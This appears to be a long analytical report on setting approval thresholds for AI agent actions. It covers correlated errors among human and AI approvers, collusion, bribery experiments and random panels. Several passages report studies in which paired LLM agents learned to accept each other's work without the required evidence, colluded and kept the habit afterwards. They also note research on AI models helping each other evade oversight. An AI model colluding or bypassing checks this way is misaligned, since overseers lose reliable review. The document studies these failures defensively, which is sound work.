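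In the backup example with five approvers, if errors are independent, 4-of-5 is best when a wrong deletion costs about $42,000 to $3.2 million, and 5-of-5 is best from there up to about $240 million. If errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, 4-of-5 is best only from about $46,000 to $180,000, and 5-of-5 only from there up to about $2.4 million. Above that, the company should refuse the deletion even if all five approve.

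At the other extreme, if a wrong deletion costs only $1,000, the best rule for an existing panel of five changes from 3-of-5 to 1-of-5. The agent's action then goes ahead unless all five approvers object.

Wrongly assuming that approvers make independent errors can greatly increase the loss when stakes are high. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $1 million. The formula for independent errors gives a 4-of-5 threshold, but when errors are correlated, this rule has a loss of about 0.93, compared with 1 for refusing every action. Requiring all five approvals cuts the loss to about 0.51.

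In Li and Hai's test, however, correlation mattered less than costs. Choosing thresholds by cost reduced the average loss by 7.75 points, and modelling correlation reduced it by only another 1.73. Modelling correlation changed the threshold in 41% of cases, though the change usually can't have affected the loss much. But the test didn't include decisions like the $1 million deletion, where κ is 10. A company should therefore estimate its costs first and consider correlation when the stakes are high.

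### When unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks

Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, they would have been wrong on 0.02%. A unanimous vote is therefore not near-certain to be right, though unanimous answers were still more reliable than the others. When the models disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

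In the backup example, five approvals multiply the odds that the action is good by about 2,400 if errors are independent, but only by about 24 if the latent correlation is 0.6. Four approvals and one refusal multiply the odds by 32 if errors are independent and by 1.8 at that correlation.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split vote that an action is good, if approvers' errors are more correlated on bad actions than on good ones. Suppose one bad action in ten fools every approver. An example is a deletion that looks routine but would break a court order none of them knows about. Each approver independently passes 11% of the other bad actions, so each still passes 20% of bad actions overall. Each also independently passes 95% of good actions.

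All five approvers then approve 77% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is about 8 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one. Exactly four approve 20% of good actions but only 0.06% of bad ones, a ratio of more than 300. Four approvals and one refusal are therefore stronger evidence that an action is good than five approvals are, because the refusal rules out the kind of bad action that fools every approver.

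This example is extreme, because few mistakes fool every approver. But Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect when they analysed legal evidence, archaeological evidence and tests for prime numbers. If there is even a small chance of a systemic failure, additional unanimous evidence can make a conclusion less certain. Li and Hai also give an example with nine approvers in which eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine.

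It's unclear how often this happens with AI approvers. Some pairs of Li and Hai's models had more strongly correlated errors on bad items than on good ones, but the average correlations, 0.60 and 0.58, were almost the same. Either way, a company would do better to find an approver who can recognise problems the others miss, such as a lawyer who keeps a list of court orders, than to wait for someone to object.

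### Is a different vendor enough?

The simplest way to make AI approvers differ is to use models from different companies, which is clearly better than running one model several times. Repeated runs can remove some random errors, but Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. After that, only the mistakes the model makes consistently were left.

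Studies disagree about how much an approver from a different vendor adds. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Together, its 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models that shared a company or architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

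*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. Models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and another company's model found 56.7%. But the second company's model may simply have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by that model. A cheaper model from another company scored no higher than the original. Song used an automatic matcher to decide which errors a review had found, and did not check its decisions by hand.

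Other results are less encouraging about mixing model families. Kohli found average correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Picking the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after accounting for the models' ability. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models.

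Ability may explain some of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that pairs of models shared more errors when the models were more accurate, especially when both were. Perhaps strong models no longer make the easy mistakes and fail on the same hard cases. Hossain and colleagues' strong models had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small ones, but adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone were still more accurate.

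In the most favourable evidence, Peng and colleagues had models check whether an agent's work met specific requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding work. But these models are rarely wrong, so independent errors would overlap even less. If the figures are the errors that both models in a pair made as a share of those that either made, independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. The correlation would then be a little over 0.2, and the three models would be worth about two independent ones.

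Adding a model from a different vendor therefore probably helps, but a company shouldn't count three vendors' models as three independent approvers. Asking the models to reason before answering doesn't reliably reduce the correlation between them. It seemed to lower the correlations between the open-weight models Li and Hai tested, but it raised the average correlation between Kohli's judges from 0.391 to 0.456.

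### Finding approvers who miss different things

A different method of checking may help more than a different model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and database changes. An approver should have blocked 560 of them. The actions were written for the tests, but they are much closer to approval requests than sentence pairs are. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the action's text, and the others were AI judges.

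The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, close to what independent errors would give. With two AI judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times what independent errors would give.

Yang also tried adding a fourth check, either the rules or another AI judge, to each of the four possible panels of three AI judges. If only an outright block counts as stopping an action, the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the panels had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. If asking a person for a review also counts, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21, so most of the rules' advantage depended on how Yang scored requests for review.

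The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on some of the actions and patched them after seeing others. On a separate set of 189 actions, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked, and their errors overlapped more with the judges' errors. An attacker who knows fixed rules can also evade them easily. But fixed rules take little compute, and an agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it.

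A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a panel. When Yang added a pack for cloud services to the rules, the rules missed a fifth fewer actions, but a panel of three AI judges already caught all the actions that the rules newly caught. A company choosing another approver should therefore test candidates on the requests that its current panel gets wrong.

Approvers can also look at different evidence. If three models read the same forged invoice, it may fool all of them, but a model that checks the supplier's bank details in the company's own records may notice the fraud. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that, in tests on payments, a rule requiring approvals based on at least two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at equal safety. For the old backups, one approver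 could check the request, another the list of court orders, and a third the log of who last opened the files.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code reviewers built on different companies' models may share fewer blind spots, but without a written specification they can only compare the code with itself, not with what its owner wanted. This fits the earlier finding that permission checkers did much better when the request stated what the agent could touch.

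Adding a person to a panel of models can help for the same reason, if the person knows something the models don't, such as why the company kept the backups. A person without such knowledge may not help, since the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed seemed to be harder for people too.

Finally, each approver can answer a different question. Asking an AI approver only one question at a time also helps. In Peng and colleagues' coding tests, every model they tried became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when it had to check four or five requirements at once. But approvers with different questions no longer catch what the others miss. If only one of them checks for court orders, the panel is no better than that approver at finding them. For the most dangerous kinds of mistake, the company may want two approvers to check the same thing in different ways.

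A company can measure how much its approvers' errors overlap by giving several of them the same planted bad requests. If two approvers each miss 20% of 200 requests, the number missed by both should be about eight if their errors are independent and about 20 if the latent correlation is 0.6. With only 50 requests, the expected counts are two and five, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Kohli's estimates also stabilized after about 200 items.

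A panel's average correlation can fall, making it look more independent, even as its majority becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues showed this by changing the correct answers in one test so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The company should therefore also read the requests that several approvers missed. If most of those requests involve court orders, for example, an approver who checks for court orders would help more than a larger panel.

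## Can approvers collude, and what makes it harder?

Collusion here means approving by agreement or mutual habit instead of by checking, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Approvers who honestly overlooked a court order would refuse the deletion if someone showed it to them, but colluding approvers would still approve because their votes don't depend on what is in the request. If an approver would approve a request whether it was good or bad, p_G equals p_B and the approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so even five such approvals add no evidence.

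### Four routes to a corrupt quorum

Some approvers collude for gain. For example, a contractor might pay the database engineer and the lawyer to approve a deletion that hides overbilling. Raising k helps here, because the contractor has to find and pay another person, who might report the offer. But larger groups also collude. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, frauds by three or more people had a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person. Larger frauds may need more people, so this doesn't mean that adding approvers makes fraud worse.

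Pressure from a superior can corrupt a quorum without a bribe. Suppose the engineer reports to the head of infrastructure, who wants to cut the storage bill. Their two votes satisfy a 2-of-3 rule but may reflect only one person's judgement. Requiring all three approvals helps a lot, because the lawyer answers to someone else. Adding two more of the head's staff and requiring four of five approvals doesn't help, because the head and three subordinates can approve the deletion without the lawyer.

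Even without a bribe or pressure from a boss, approvers can fall into a shared habit of approving requests unread. Each one sees that the others approve everything and that nothing goes wrong, and stops reading. Raising k can make this worse by giving everyone more colleagues to rely on.

AI approvers can also share weights or rewards. Three copies of one model may all decide that a rule doesn't apply, without exchanging a message. Models from different companies may do the same if their operator rewards them all for finishing tasks. Adding another approver with the same reason to approve a request achieves little, even if they all understand the request. Researchers also study whether AI models might deliberately help one another evade oversight.

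### How rule-following agents learn to stop checking

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a game that shows how AI agents can fall into a habit of approval. Luo, Fu and colleagues analysed the game in *PROVE* (2026) and tried to train agents out of the habit.

Two agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both complete a task, such as checking code for bugs, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. But logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000. Neither agent ever receives a complete log, so the rule requires both to reject.

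In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log. Greater ability didn't prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks on the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, yet both agents accepted work without the log in 82% of its episodes. The lowest rate was 14%, for the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B.

The feedback causes this. After each episode, the agents earn 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that gets about 87% of its tasks right, so an agent that follows the rule and rejects its partner's work usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

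The agent then writes a private note about what to do differently. In one run it wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." In the next episode it accepts, earns the points and sees no reason to go back to rejecting. Its partner learns to do the same. No Qwen agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all had done so by the sixth.

The notes seem to affect whether agents accept work. In the original study's runs with Qwen, agents that had been rejecting work accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after writing a note that relaxed the rule, compared with 11.4% after other notes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

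These agents were responding correctly to their incentives. If the partner is right with probability p and the agent has no evidence, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.87, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points, compared with 1.3 for rejecting.

An obvious remedy is to penalise harmful approvals. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty of λ (lambda) for accepting bad work. Accepting without evidence still pays unless λ is greater than

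(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99, and the required penalty grows without limit as partners improve. In effect, the penalty must raise the cost ratio, κ, above 1.

A company that judges its approvers by outcomes creates the same incentive. The backup example has one bad request for every hundred good ones, so someone who approves every request without reading it is right about 99% of the time. A careful colleague who refuses whenever information is missing will usually have blocked a harmless action.

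### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Without it, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work was fine, so rejecting is the better choice however reliable the partner is. Rejecting everything still isn't the best strategy, because getting the log and judging it correctly earns more.

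After training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. They still received the same kind of misleading feedback during the game, and more of it, because they rejected more often.

When a trained agent played with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. One faithful approver was enough to stop most collusion because both agents had to accept. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two untrained approvers could outvote the faithful one.

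The method has been tested only in this game, with pairs of agents and one rule about evidence. It also needs a rule that a program can check. A program can confirm that a log arrived, but not that a lawyer properly considered whether a court order applies. When Luo and colleagues let the agents send whole logs, the trained agents still accepted without a verified log in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. But in nearly two-thirds of those cases, the log had arrived almost complete or in a format that the check didn't recognise.

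If a program can check for the evidence, the approval gate can ignore approvals that lack it, and a company may not need to retrain anything. This would have stopped every unverified acceptance in the game, but it wouldn't make an approver read the log after receiving it.

### Collusion can outlast its cause

Removing the incentive may not undo the habit. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, took pairs of agents that had already started colluding in a version of the same game and changed one thing at a time. The study used 15 pairs from each of three models. The share of later episodes in which both agents accepted was:

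| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

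The penalty cancelled the whole reward for a correct verdict, so an agent that accepted without the log could at best break even. Most still accepted without it. The agents may not have understood the penalty when it came without an explanation, but two of the three models changed little even when it was explained.

Replacing one member of a colluding pair also had limited success. If rewards had stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If rewards continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different company.

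The most reliable fix was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now get through, and gave them deliberately faulty work to review, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that much of the original behaviour was a response to an impossible rule, and Cahyono calls that behaviour a reasonable adaptation. A company should check that its approvers can obtain the evidence its rules demand.

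The study may overstate how persistent collusion is, because it included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The agents could also see their entire history, which many real systems don't allow.

### Bribery when two officials must agree

Requiring a second signature is a standard defence against bribery, known as the four-eyes principle. In a laboratory test, it made bribery more common.

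In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 people play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity.

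In some groups, a favour went ahead only if two officials agreed to it. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. Either official could block the favour by continuing to refuse.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a favour. With two, the figure was 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, each at the single official's rate, both would have agreed to only about 6% of deals. Bribers offered more when the officials had to split the money.

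When the two officials initially disagreed about granting the favour, the one who objected usually gave up their veto, and the deal went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Of the 132 chat statements Schikora classified, about 56% included arguments about how to earn more from the briber over time, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

The sums were small, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. The officials also faced no risk of being caught, although the cost of granting a favour was partly meant to represent that risk. Real officials could lose their careers, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. The result is still a serious problem for any calculation that treats the chances of corruption as independent and multiplies them.

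Other experiments suggest that communication matters. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch in which two bribers, instead of two officials, had to agree without talking to each other. Requiring agreement reduced bribes when people played repeatedly, but had no effect when they played only once.

Horten then tested the effect of communication directly with 177 people, mostly students. Two officials decided whether to accept a bribe, either without talking or after a 30-second chat. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes in both cases. But both officials accepted the same bribe 25% of the time without the chat, as independent choices would predict, and 41% of the time with it. By the formula for the effective number of approvers, the two officials who could chat counted as only about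 1.3 independent approvers. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a student seminar paper in which participants earned snacks and the "harm" was a torn sheet of paper.

A go-between may have a similar effect. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two people helped prevent corruption, but that well-informed intermediaries completely cancelled the benefit.

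Approvers still need some way to explain their doubts, because talking can help honest approvers under a unanimity rule. One compromise is to ban private discussion and have them write comments on the request, where an auditor can read them later. Their rewards should differ too. Weisel and Shalvi, in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found that people who collaborated on equal terms were especially prone to corruption, and that corruption fell when partners' profits weren't aligned. A company that gives the engineer a bonus for cutting storage costs shouldn't give the lawyer the same bonus.

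### Drawing approvers at random

Suppose a company has 20 qualified approvers, three of whom are colluding. If any two of the 20 can approve a request, the colluders can approve whatever they like. If the company instead picks two approvers at random and requires both to approve, both are colluders in 3 of the 190 possible pairs, or 1.6%. If it picks three and requires all of them to approve, all three are colluders in one of 1,140 possible trios, or 0.09%.

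The chance that colluders can approve a request by themselves depends on the rule for the drawn panel and on how many of them there are:

| Rule for the drawn panel | 3 colluders among 20 | 15 colluders among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 2-of-3 | 4.6% | 86% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.09% | 40% |
| 4-of-5 | 0% | 63% |

A random draw makes bribery much more expensive. A briber needs to pay two people to control a fixed pair, but 15 of the 20 to have at least an even chance of controlling a random pair. If the gate keeps the names secret until the vote is over, the briber also can't target the people who were drawn.

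The 1.6% figure understates the damage three colluders can do, because honest approvers also make mistakes. If each honest approver independently lets through 20% of bad actions, a random pair of approvers lets through 9.8% of them, compared with 4% if nobody colludes. A random trio lets through 2.9%, compared with 0.8%.

More bad requests would pass if colluders could also persuade honest approvers. About 27% of random pairs contain one colluder and one honest approver. If the two can talk, and the colluder wins the other over as often as Schikora's corrupt officials did when they split the bribe, collusion or persuasion would get about 16% of bad requests approved. Preventing private discussion could therefore matter more than adding a third approver.

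Even a small chance of drawing two corrupt approvers adds up over many requests. An agent that makes 200 requests a day would get such a pair about three times a day. If it could withdraw and resubmit a request to get a new draw, it would have an even chance of getting a corrupt pair within 44 draws. The gate should therefore draw the approvers only once the request is final, and send any resubmission back to the same people.

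Random selection can also leave out people with the needed expertise. If only the lawyers know about court orders, a random pair of engineers will miss them. The company could draw one engineer and one lawyer instead, but each would then come from a smaller pool. If there are only two lawyers and one is corrupt, the draw will pick the corrupt one half the time.

Choosing approvers at random gives little protection when most of the pool has the same problem. If 15 of the 20 approve everything out of habit, the table's last column applies even though nobody bribed them. If all 20 answer to the same manager or are copies of one model, it hardly matters which ones the gate picks.

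### Rotation, secret votes, reporting lines and audits

Rotation breaks up relationships in which people come to trust each other to return favours. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that corruption becomes more likely the longer partners cooperate, especially if they know each other well. Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* compared fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random every round. Rotation reduced bribes by almost half and harmful decisions due to bribery by two-thirds.

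Later experiments found that rotation affects officials more consistently than bribers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, but only the German bribers clearly cut back.

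These experiments separated officials from bribers but didn't test separating approvers from one another. A company could do both by drawing a new panel for every request, which goes further than moving staff once a year. Cahyono's results suggest that rotation works less well for AI agents that keep their memories and rewards, because the remaining agent keeps the same habit with a new partner.

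Secret votes mainly protect approvers from pressure, and secrecy is hard to keep on a small panel. If the head of infrastructure and an engineer are the only two approvers, and the head approves a request that the panel refuses, the head knows how the engineer voted. On a larger panel that doesn't need unanimity, someone who has taken a bribe can refuse the request and claim to have approved it, and the briber can't be sure whether that's true. The gate should show managers and requesters only the result, but keep a record of each vote for auditors.

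Separate reporting lines deal with pressure on approvers more directly. At least one required approver should be someone whose pay, promotion and workload the requester's manager doesn't control. This does little to prevent bribes from outside the company, and nothing to make approvers read the requests they approve.

A later audit can catch any of the four kinds of collusion if the auditor is independent. Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor could report attempted bribes, but had to pay to do so, with only a 50% chance that the briber would be fined. Both conditions discourage reporting, as they do in real life. A company should make it easy for auditors to report a suspicious approval, and should act on their reports.

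Audits deter people more when auditors check a larger share of approvals. If auditors check 5% of approvals and always recognise a corrupt one, a $5,000 bribe stops being worthwhile once getting caught costs the approver more than $100,000. If they check 20%, that threshold falls to $25,000. An AI approver has no salary or reputation to lose, so an audit is more useful for deciding when to retrain or replace it.

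Auditors should ask what evidence each approver looked at, as well as whether the action turned out well, because most actions approved without reading the evidence also turn out well.

Random panels also make suspicious patterns easier to find, because chance decides who works with whom. Suppose an approver normally refuses 8% of requests but has refused none of the 50 they reviewed with one colleague. This would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. But 20 approvers form 190 pairs, so around three pairs could look this suspicious by chance, and the auditor should read the requests before accusing anyone.

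## When does requiring more approvals block actions that should happen?

Most defences against careless or corrupt approvers require more people to agree, but each extra person might be absent or object wrongly. It takes k approvals to let a bad action through and n − k + 1 refusals or silences to block a good one. A company can use these two counts to work out how large k and n must be to withstand a given number of corrupt and absent approvers.

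### How many approvers are enough?

Suppose up to f approvers are corrupt and up to u others are absent. The corrupt approvers must not be able to reach the threshold alone, so k must be at least f + 1. The approvers who are present must be able to reach it, so n must be at least k + u. The smallest rule that withstands one corrupt approver and one absence is 2-of-3.

This assumes that corrupt approvers approve good actions like everyone else. If they refuse instead, the honest approvers who are present must reach the threshold by themselves, so n must be at least k + f + u. With the lowest safe threshold, k = f + 1, the minimum is 2f + u + 1, or 2f + 1 if nobody is absent. One corrupt approver and one absence now require 2-of-4.

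Engineers use the same arithmetic for services that run on several computers at once. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes software that keeps a service running despite a chosen number of failures, whether machines go silent or give wrong answers. The formula above gives the number of machines it needs to carry out requests. Users set separate limits for the two kinds of failure, partly because machines probably go silent more often than they give wrong answers. Approvers are presumably also absent more often than they are bribed.

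In Clement and colleagues' work, agreeing on the order of requests takes more machines, four instead of three in the smallest case. Order can matter for approvals too. If two copies of the old backups remain, deleting either one is harmless, but deleting both is not. A single gate that handles requests one at a time avoids this problem.

These bounds don't account for honest mistakes. Under a 2-of-3 rule with one corrupt approver, a bad action passes if either of the others mistakenly approves it, which happens 36% of the time if each lets through one bad action in five. To withstand one honest mistake as well, k must be at least f + 2. With one corrupt approver and one absence, this requires a 3-of-5 rule.

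### The effect of adding approvers

Suppose each approver is available 90% of the time, an attacker has compromised each approver's account with probability 5%, and all of these chances are independent. The binomial formula then gives:

| Rule | Enough approvers are available | An attacker controls enough approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
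| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |

Adding approvers while k stays at 2 makes the rule easier for everyone to satisfy, including attackers. Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-5 almost eliminates the risk that absent approvers block an action, but makes a successful attack nine times as likely. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces both risks, if the company can find two more people who understand the requests.

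Absences often coincide, as errors do. If the whole team is away 2% of the time, or if all five AI approvers depend on a provider that is down 2% of the time, the panel is available at most 98% of the time, whatever k is. Approvers in different time zones are less likely to be away at the same time, even if they make the same mistakes.

Absence also changes the best threshold. In the running example, the best rule at κ = 1 was 4-of-5. If silence counts as refusal and each approver is available 90% of the time, that rule blocks 15.6% of good actions instead of 2.3%. A 3-of-5 rule blocks only 2.4% but lets through 4.4% of bad actions, so it is the better choice until κ reaches about 3.4. But a lower threshold weakens the check on days when everyone is present. Finding a replacement for the absent approver is better, if the company can do it quickly.

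In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and decryption needed all three parts. One trustee lost their part, so nobody could read the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three parts to stop any two trustees from colluding, which seemed a much greater risk than locking themselves out, according to heise online's *WTF*. It had to run the election again. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association decided to require only two of the three parts in future, which means that two trustees could now collude.

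Bitcoin owners face a similar choice when they require several signatures to spend their coins. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) treats the threshold as a balance between theft and locking yourself out, and argues against choosing 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 by convention. Its model considers only the fraction k/n, so it treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent. But with the percentages above, a 4-of-6 panel is available 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than a 2-of-3 panel, and an attacker is about 80 times less likely to control enough approvals.

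### The cost of reaching agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers two burdens on each member. The first is the harm that other people's decisions may do to them, which falls as more people must agree and reaches zero under unanimity, because each member can then block anything harmful to them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people must agree. The best rule is the one with the lowest total burden.

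Agreement becomes especially hard to reach near unanimity. If 60 people out of 100 must agree and one demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. If all 100 must agree, each can hold out for a larger share of the benefits. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of towns where any 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. The applicant needs the consent of about four-fifths of the neighbours, which is much easier to get than everyone's.

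Some of Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning applies well to AI agents. They conclude that more damaging decisions call for stricter rules, and that there is no special reason to prefer a simple majority. They also expect people to agree more easily on a general rule than on a particular decision, because nobody knows yet whom the rule will favour. This is a reason for a company to set k for a class of actions before any request arrives.

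The voters in the theory, however, have conflicting interests and spend their time bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock point out that if everyone served a common good that was easy to identify, voting rules that take a lot of time and effort would have little support. The engineer and the lawyer mostly want the same thing for the company, and disagree because they know different things. They mainly spend time reading and waiting, and the fifth approver spends about as long reading as the second.

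In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. The voters in their theory know when a decision would harm them. When approvers make mistakes, unanimity blocks many good actions even if reviews are free and instant. It also protects a company less well than it protects those voters, because five approvers can all miss the same court order.

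Bargaining can return if approvers have separate budgets. Suppose the legal department would pay for any lost records, while the infrastructure department pays for storage. Legal then has a reason to refuse even a sensible deletion until infrastructure agrees to share the risk. Hold-outs are even more likely when the approvers are separate companies or governments.

### When refusing leaves the danger in place

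A veto is a safeguard only if doing nothing is safe. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, discuss the objection that strict voting rules favour whatever already exists. Suppose five people vote and a change needs a two-thirds majority, which means four votes. If three people want the change, it fails, because the two who oppose it are enough to block it.

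Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan's emphasis on unanimity partly by asking critics how else they would judge the existing state than by whether people agree to it. Another standard may be hard to find for a constitution, but a company can often estimate what leaving things alone would cost. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that a universal right of consent is impossible. A company's divided panel is a small example, because if one approver wants a change and another doesn't, one of them will have to live with an outcome they opposed.

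Suppose an agent asks to install a security patch. One patch in 20 is faulty and would cause $10,000 of downtime, while failing to install a good one leaves a hole that costs $100,000 on average. With the usual approvers and $20 per review, the expected costs are:

| Rule | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| No approval | $500 |
| 1-of-3 | $316 |
| 2-of-3 | $801 |
| 3-of-3 | $13,613 |

Letting any one of the three panel members approve the patch gives the lowest loss. Requiring all three to approve gives 27 times the loss of asking nobody, because the panel then blocks about one good patch in seven.

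Governments could face this problem with safety rules for AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips with an attached processor that enforces rules, such as a ban on training very large models that haven't passed safety checks. In the paper's basic design, several major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules.

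Requiring every state to sign protects each one from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant state decide how much risk everyone takes, since no new restriction can take effect without its signature. Adding signatories usually makes this problem worse. If each state independently recognised a real danger 80% of the time, three states would all agree to a necessary rule 51% of the time, and ten states only 11% of the time. A state that had secretly found a way around the existing rules could also block changes to keep its advantage.

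Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should expire, perhaps after three months. If the states can't agree on new rules by then, the chips stop working. A state can then no longer keep old, inadequate rules in force by refusing to sign, but it can threaten to shut down everyone's chips. A state that had escaped the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips.

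To prevent this, some states could have the power to extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If extension takes two signatures out of three, any two states can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands.

Letting k of n states change the rules would prevent any one state from vetoing a change, but a majority could then slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes on their own. They also discuss a fallback that always permits small-scale computing. It would be hard to build, but it would make it less disastrous if the rules expired.

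A company can use expiry more easily because its approvers are less likely to withhold approval to extract concessions from each other. If an agent's access to customer records lapses every three months unless two people renew it, an approver who does nothing no longer leaves a risky permission in place.

### Should stopping an action need fewer approvals than starting it?

There are two reasons to let one person stop an action that needed several approvals to start. Stopping an action by mistake usually causes some delay, but an action started by mistake may be impossible to undo. Someone who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may also not have time to find a second person.

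But a low threshold for stopping also makes sabotage easy. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie chose a licensing system in which a chip can run with a licence from any one of several major states. Disabling the chip would therefore take all of those states, so a 1-of-n rule for running is also an n-of-n rule for stopping.

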